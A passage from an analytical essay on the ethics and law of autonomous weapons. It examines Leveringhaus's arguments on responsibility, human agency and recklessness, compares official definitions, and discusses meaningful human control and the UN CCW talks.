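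Leveringhaus has two further replies. The first is that killing in war may not require a responsible killer. According to one tradition in moral philosophy, people who are responsible for an unjust threat are liable to attack, so killing them is permissible whatever the killer's state of mind. This would not cover the surrendering soldiers, who no longer threaten anyone. The second is that states can take responsibility where individuals can't. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales went on a shooting rampage, even though he had acted outside the chain of command. Compensation matters to the families, but it doesn't establish who was at fault.

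### Commanders, start buttons and institutions

Other philosophers also try to close the gap by looking at commanders. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that they can be responsible because they are in command. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the legal rule requiring combatants to distinguish between lawful and unlawful targets mainly regulates how people use weapons, so the question is what precautions a commander must take with an autonomous one.

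Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, comes closest to the executor thesis. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person has pressed a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio denies that they decided to do this, because they only executed a program that allowed them to adapt. But he thinks that holding the person at the button entirely responsible for the altered car "may be too much." His hesitation is sensible, because we can't tell how much of the outcome a person chose just from the fact that they started the process.

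Robillard (2017) argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that the assumption behind the responsibility gap is incoherent, because a weapon can't make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Either the weapon is a human institution in physical form, or it is a genuine agent, in which case it bears responsibility and also has rights or interests. In *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018), a New York Times essay, Robillard favors the first option. He argues that designers write their intentions into the software, and other people choose to build and use it. Dividing the blame among them is hard, but in his view no harder in principle than it was after the Challenger disaster or the BP oil spill.

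Robillard and Leveringhaus agree that critics shouldn't shift responsibility from people to machines, but Robillard spreads it across an institution, while Leveringhaus assigns it mainly to the programmer and the chain of command. Robillard's picture is more realistic if a company designed the target profile and an officer only switched the weapon on. But he considers only an institution or a fully responsible agent, which leaves out cases in between, such as Sparrow's example of child soldiers, who make decisions but cannot fully understand what they are doing. Misselhorn goes further and regards agency without responsibility as the central feature of AI systems.

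Robillard also asks whether an army of people carrying out exactly the same procedure as the robot's software would be any less morally problematic. Leveringhaus has a reason to say yes, because any of those people could stop.

### A decision nobody can take back

Leveringhaus's moral objection is that no human can revise the decision to kill after the weapon is deployed. The objection can't be that machines have started deciding who dies if the machine only carries out a human decision. In a passage of the article quoted in *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), Leveringhaus says that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target." The 2022 chapter calls this the Argument from Human Agency. Soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even when ordered to, but an autonomous weapon will carry out its program once it has micro-chosen a human target.

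George Orwell described such a moment from the Spanish Civil War, in a passage that the just war theorist Michael Walzer made famous. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The laws of war would have allowed Orwell to shoot, but he didn't, partly because a man in that state seemed a fellow creature and not a "Fascist." Tam might also have spared the man, but Tam isn't there, and the weapon has no instruction to spare a soldier in that state.

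One objection is that sparing combatants can't matter much morally if they have no right not to be killed. Leveringhaus replies that rights are not the whole of morality. Killing someone may be permissible even though letting him live would be better, especially in war, where people become targets merely by being combatants.

Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, build a legal argument on this. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not oblige them to, whereas autonomous weapons might always use all the force the law allows. They put more weight on choice itself than on compassion, since a soldier might hold fire on a whim. They admit that their argument would weaken if engineers built weapons that imitated human restraint. A rule such as "do not fire at people who are undressed" would have saved Orwell's soldier, but it would not help someone in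 a situation nobody had thought of. Leveringhaus's argument is strongest for those cases.

Human discretion also has drawbacks. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) criticizes objections to autonomous weapons that rely on human qualities such as compassion. He argues that anyone who counts the soldiers who show mercy must also count those who intentionally kill civilians.

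High-altitude bombing already makes it difficult to revise a decision to kill, because the pilot sees nothing that might prompt a change of mind. Leveringhaus answers that the pilot still has to decide whether to press the button, but concedes that the argument makes many established weapons look worse than people commonly assume. The mortar, which Leveringhaus used to show that autonomous killing resembles ordinary killing, creates a similar difficulty because nobody can call back a shell in flight. There is an important difference of degree, since the artillery operator can hold fire until seconds before the explosion, while Tam's last chance may come days before the weapon meets anyone.

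Leveringhaus also concedes that a large enough reduction in casualties could justify killing a combatant with an autonomous weapon, since doing so breaks no obligation to that combatant. He says only that something is lost when artificial agency replaces human agency, and that defenders of the weapons have to show that the gains make up for the loss.

### Whether anyone has a duty to kill

Misselhorn thinks the argument holds only if soldiers are never morally obliged to kill, because the freedom to do otherwise has no value when doing otherwise would be wrong. In the book, Leveringhaus discusses a bank robber who has taken a hostage, and agrees that it would be inappropriate to let the robber get away out of compassion. Leveringhaus treats the case as self-defense extended to another person. Misselhorn doubts that this is enough, because people may give up their own right to self-defense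 but can't so easily abandon a hostage.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed software to make weapons follow the laws of war, would let a weapon kill only when there is an obligation to. According to Misselhorn, Arkin derives this obligation from military necessity. Misselhorn replies that necessity comes in degrees (Arkin lists five), while duties are unconditional. Destroying one enemy convoy rarely decides a war, so soldiers may be permitted to attack it but have no moral duty to. Misselhorn concludes that the Argument from Human Agency stands, and that it is wrong to delegate decisions about life and death to machines even in war.

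That conclusion is stronger than the one Leveringhaus reached in 2022, and the convoy example doesn't fully support it. A soldier guarding a village against attackers about to massacre its inhabitants looks much more like the hostage's rescuer than like someone ambushing a convoy. If that soldier has a duty to shoot, the freedom not to shoot has little value in that situation, and an objection to using a machine would need another basis, such as the risk that it would shoot the villagers.

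## Why the definition matters for ethics and for a treaty

Leveringhaus thinks the debate over killer robots should start with what kind of machine they are, because whether a machine would shoot the villagers it was sent to protect depends on that. In the 2013 essay, Leveringhaus asked how anyone could ban killer robots without knowing precisely what they are, and suspected that opposition to them was based more on gut feeling than on definitions.

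Leveringhaus broadened the question in the 2016 book, asking how people can discuss the ethical and legal issues if they don't know what these weapons are. Most people know roughly what a landmine is and can tell a fighter jet from an airliner. They have no comparable idea of an autonomous weapon, partly because nobody had yet built some of the systems that campaigners wanted to ban.

The 2016 version's claim about law is more plausible than its claim about moral argument. People can argue usefully about a weapon they have defined only roughly, as Sparrow and his critics had been doing for years. A treaty has to be more exact because a government that signs one needs to know, for instance, whether it must remove the guns from its frigates.

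### Weapons that hunt people and weapons that hunt tanks

In the 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus asks whether Guterres's condemnation of machines that take lives applies only to weapons programmed to attack people. If so, it leaves out an autonomous submarine that hunts other submarines, or a robot that destroys tanks. Leveringhaus expects armed forces to be more interested in weapons like these because machines can identify such targets more reliably than they can identify people.

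Leveringhaus accepts that a machine could learn to distinguish a person from an object, but not a combatant from a civilian. A radar station emits a distinctive signal, whereas a person's status often depends on what they are doing and why. Leveringhaus and Giacca point out that a robot would have to tell a child with a toy gun from a soldier with a machine gun, and a sniper lying on the ground from a wounded soldier, whom the law protects. In many civil wars, civilians join the fighting and then leave it. They lose their legal protection only while they are taking part, and even human soldiers find it hard to tell when they are.

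In 2022 Leveringhaus also found it hard to see how engineers could ever give a machine this kind of judgment. That prediction is less secure than the examples, since AI has advanced a lot since then. But better software would not solve the whole problem, because if a sniper and a wounded man look the same from the air, the image may not contain the information needed to tell them apart.

Leveringhaus concludes that using an autonomous weapon to kill people deliberately would violate the rules of just conduct in war. The arguments about dignity, responsibility and human agency therefore concern an idealized machine that never mistakes a farmer for a soldier. Philosophers need this idealization to ask whether autonomous killing would be wrong even if the machines worked perfectly. But a debate limited to such machines leaves out most of the weapons that Leveringhaus expects armies to build.

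The contrast between human and material targets is less sharp than it looks, because tanks usually have crews. In his own book, Leveringhaus counts a death as a side effect only if the attackers neither benefit from it nor make the victim part of their plan. An army that destroys a crewed tank benefits from the crew's deaths, so the crew could raise the same objections about dignity and human agency as an infantryman could. The tank hunter mainly avoids the problem of recognizing a legitimate target.

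Leveringhaus's definition also doesn't quite direct the debate toward one set of problems or the other, since the tank hunter and Tam's weapon both fit it and differ only in their target category. Philosophers who picture a robot soldier have chosen a narrow example, but their definition may still be right. A definition does affect the debate when it specifies the target. Taddeo and Blanchard, for instance, treat lethal autonomous weapons as the subset of autonomous weapons whose goal is to use force against human beings, so anyone who discussed only that subset could ignore the submarine hunter.

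### Accidents and recklessness

Leveringhaus's main worry about weapons aimed at objects is harm that nobody intended or foresaw. An autonomous tank might run over a civilian while speeding toward its target, or a submarine might misidentify a boat carrying refugees as an enemy vessel. A robot that learns might start to classify children in general as threats after a child throws a rock at it during an occupation.

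People may also be unable to regain control of the weapon. It is unclear how anyone would switch off an autonomous submarine at an undisclosed position on the high seas after a war had ended. Leveringhaus compares such weapons to landmines and unexploded munitions, which keep killing people in peacetime, but thinks an abandoned autonomous weapon could remain much more ready for combat. A timer like the one Wood recommends would partly solve this problem, and Leveringhaus accepts that engineers may find other solutions.

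A stealthy weapon that needs no radio contact could also destroy a military base or a research facility without much public scrutiny. In 2013 Leveringhaus dismissed the fear that robots would make war riskless, pointing out that the United States had many drones and was still anxious to stay out of Syria's civil war. The narrower concern in 2022 is that autonomous weapons might not cause more wars but could encourage covert attacks too small to count as wars.

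Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. Leveringhaus argues that people who deploy an autonomous weapon know that it is powerful and somewhat unpredictable, and know that they may not be able to stop it if it goes wrong. Deploying one might be acceptable in an extremely remote area, but most recent military operations have taken place in far less remote areas. Leveringhaus therefore calls deployment "with few exceptions, morally reckless." Precision weapons may already have encouraged this kind of recklessness, since armies that trust the weapons' accuracy use them over crowded cities, where accidents are bound to happen.

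Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus answers that machines can't replace soldiers in operations against enemy combatants, so human errors and crimes there would continue, and that machines were unlikely to perform better than people. Leveringhaus also argues that a fully armed weapons system can do far more damage than any single soldier. This comparison is unfair, because an autonomous tank would replace a crewed tank, which can do just as much damage. A better argument is that a crew can notice a mistake and stop.

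Whether deploying autonomous weapons is reckless depends heavily on the definition. The 2022 argument concerns weapons that are less predictable than automated ones, so it doesn't apply to a ship's close-in gun, which also fires by itself but which even human rights groups accept. If "autonomous weapon" meant any weapon that attacks without an operator, it would include such guns, and it would be much harder to show that most deployment is reckless. Leveringhaus is therefore right that people need to define these weapons before they can judge them morally.

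### What a ban would cover

Existing weapons such as the naval gun also make a treaty difficult to draft. Leveringhaus and Giacca argued in 2014 that the available definitions fit a wide range of existing systems that nobody considers a legal or moral problem. A government that opposes a ban can therefore say that future weapons lie on a continuum with existing ones and need no new law. If states did agree on a ban, they might fill it with exceptions for their current automated systems, and powerful states would want more exceptions for the weapons they were planning.

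A year later, Leveringhaus and de Greef complained that the campaigners' definition, a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention, lacks context. It does not distinguish a strike in Yemen from the defense of a ship. The two wanted armed forces, human rights groups and experts on the laws of war to agree on how much autonomy is acceptable in which setting.

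Official definitions differ in which weapons they include. The American definition dates from 2012, and according to Human Rights Watch (2023) the Pentagon kept it when it revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. The full wording appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the definition may have changed since. The table compares the 2023 wording with older definitions from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the UK Ministry of Defence, both of which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce. It applies only the definitions, not any special rules for particular weapons.

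| Definition | Ship's close-in gun | Landmine | Remotely piloted drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US, 2023:** once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | Yes, when it fires by itself, even under supervision | Unclear, because a pressure trigger may not "select" anything | No, an operator selects the target |
| **ICRC, 2016:** can select and attack targets "without human intervention"; selecting can mean detecting | Yes, when it fires by itself | Arguably, if a pressure trigger "detects" a target | No, an operator selects the target |
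| **UK, 2018:** "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" | No | No | No |

All three definitions exclude the drone, but not all of them exclude the gun. The British one sets a much higher threshold than the others. Taddeo and Blanchard thought in 2022 that AI was very unlikely to reach it. That is less certain now that AI agents routinely carry out loosely worded instructions, but a close-in gun certainly doesn't meet the threshold. Britain has said it has no plans to develop weapons that meet its definition. Article 36 objected that such a promise could look progressive without restricting what Britain builds.

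China's 2018 definition is narrower still. Its five characteristics include being impossible to stop once started and killing regardless of conditions and targets. But as Leveringhaus and Giacca explain, the law already prohibits weapons that no one can aim at a specific military target. A ban on China's terms would therefore add very little.

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions and found that their different emphases lead to different approaches to the law and ethics of these weapons. The American and ICRC definitions focus on human intervention, while the French and Chinese ones also mention learning. Thirty states had reportedly endorsed a ban by August 2020, although there was no shared understanding of what it would prohibit. Taddeo and Blanchard also quote a warning from the UN's disarmament research institute that both supporters and opponents will look for definitions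 that serve their interests. This complicates Leveringhaus's claim, because if governments choose definitions to protect the weapons they want, their disagreement is partly causing the confusion, and a better definition wouldn't end that disagreement.

How broad a definition can be also depends on the rule attached to it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers the design, testing and use of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can accept a definition that includes its own naval guns because the directive regulates these weapons and does not ban them. A treaty that banned all weapons under the same definition would ban those guns too.

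### Judging each case

Leveringhaus and Giacca proposed regulating robotic weapons case by case, relying on a legal distinction between a weapon's nature and its use. An AK-47 is a lawful weapon, although somebody could use it to shoot civilians, whereas a weapon loaded with poison is unlawful by nature. An autonomous weapon might be too inaccurate to use lawfully in a town but lawful on the high seas, in a desert or in outer space, where there are no civilians. So the law can't treat all autonomous weapons as indiscriminate by nature.

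Leveringhaus and Giacca proposed that governments and armed forces specify where, and for what purposes, they may use each kind of weapon, and make someone in the chain of command responsible for it. Designers might also install "black boxes" to record what the machine did. Machines would support human decisions rather than replace them, so Leveringhaus and Giacca called genuine out-of-the-loop systems undesirable. They also advised against using autonomous weapons directly against people.

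This approach needs a definition much less than a ban does. Leveringhaus and Giacca want regular legal reviews of all robotic weapons, including remote-controlled ones, so a reviewer can ask what a weapon will do in a given place without first deciding whether it is automated or autonomous. Only their advice against out-of-the-loop systems requires some classification, which is based on the operator's role.

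Judging each case separately has a weakness, because governments would mostly be judging their own weapons. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers, and it wants an international treaty. Leveringhaus and Giacca call for international cooperation on standards of care, but states can ignore a jointly developed standard more easily than a prohibition.

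### Meaningful human control

The strongest objection to Leveringhaus is that a treaty may not have to define autonomy precisely. It could instead specify what people must do whenever they use a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argue that a requirement of "meaningful human control" avoids having to distinguish autonomy from automation. They think negotiators are more likely to agree on how much control people should have than on where autonomy begins. The phrase is also easy to understand, and vague enough for governments with different positions to accept.

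Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that "meaningful" still needs content. They want human control to prevent unlawful attacks when a machine fails, to ensure that someone is accountable, and to leave decisions about people's lives and property to a moral agent. They then set out five levels of control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
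3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a supervisor can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

The first two levels would be the default. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules about what a weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. If a weapon defends a ship or a base, for example, then the fourth level may be enough, which would allow the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome. If a weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, then people should keep more control. The fifth level would never count as meaningful control.

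Under the proposal, part of the difficulty becomes deciding what "meaningful" means. The Dutch government has held that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, a view Amoroso and Tamburrini consider too permissive for weapons that search for targets of opportunity. Taddeo and Blanchard hold that a weapon can in principle be fully autonomous and still under meaningful control. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment," and told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

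Old questions about the machine also come up again, including what it means to "select" a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* describes a commander who sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, so it searches the area for them one by one. The commander chose the targets if selecting the formation counts as selecting each tank in it; otherwise, the swarm is choosing them. A treaty that requires a human to select the target has to define whether selecting a group counts as selecting its members.

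The exception for defensive guns is also hard to justify by human control alone. A supervisor who has half a second to veto a shot, as Singer said of the C-RAM, can hardly prevent an unlawful attack. A better justification is that the gun has a narrow task in a fairly predictable environment, which is close to Leveringhaus and Giacca's account of why automated systems work well.

Even so, the objection succeeds against the strict form of Leveringhaus's claim. Negotiators could disagree about whether a naval gun is autonomous and still agree that nobody may send a learning weapon into a city unless a person approves each target. They need to know what the machine does, but they don't need a single definition that covers all autonomous weapons. The if-then rules also supply the context that Leveringhaus and de Greef found missing from the campaigners' definition.

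### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since agreeing on a mandate in 2013. The summaries in Taddeo and Blanchard show that progress on a definition was slow. In 2017, some participants considered it premature to work on one. The next year, the expert group noted that a purely technical threshold would be difficult because autonomy is a spectrum. In 2019, it agreed that autonomy in identifying, selecting or engaging a target was one of the essential characteristics of these weapons.

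The group's latest working characterization, which Lundgren and Wood quote, refers to the same three functions, but it is not yet a settled legal definition. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but states did not conclude one.

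Even so, the expert group was discussing a draft text by 2025. According to Just Security, the discussion still included how to define these weapons, and disagreement over this is one reason the talks have made only modest progress.

States have therefore reached the drafting stage without settling exactly what an autonomous weapon is, which Leveringhaus's 2013 question suggested would be hard. But the 2014 warning about exceptions is still relevant, because the three functions in the working characterization, read literally, describe a Phalanx gun firing by itself as well as a machine that hunts tanks. If the experts want to restrict the tank hunter but not the gun, they will have to write an exception for the gun or set different levels of human control for the two weapons.
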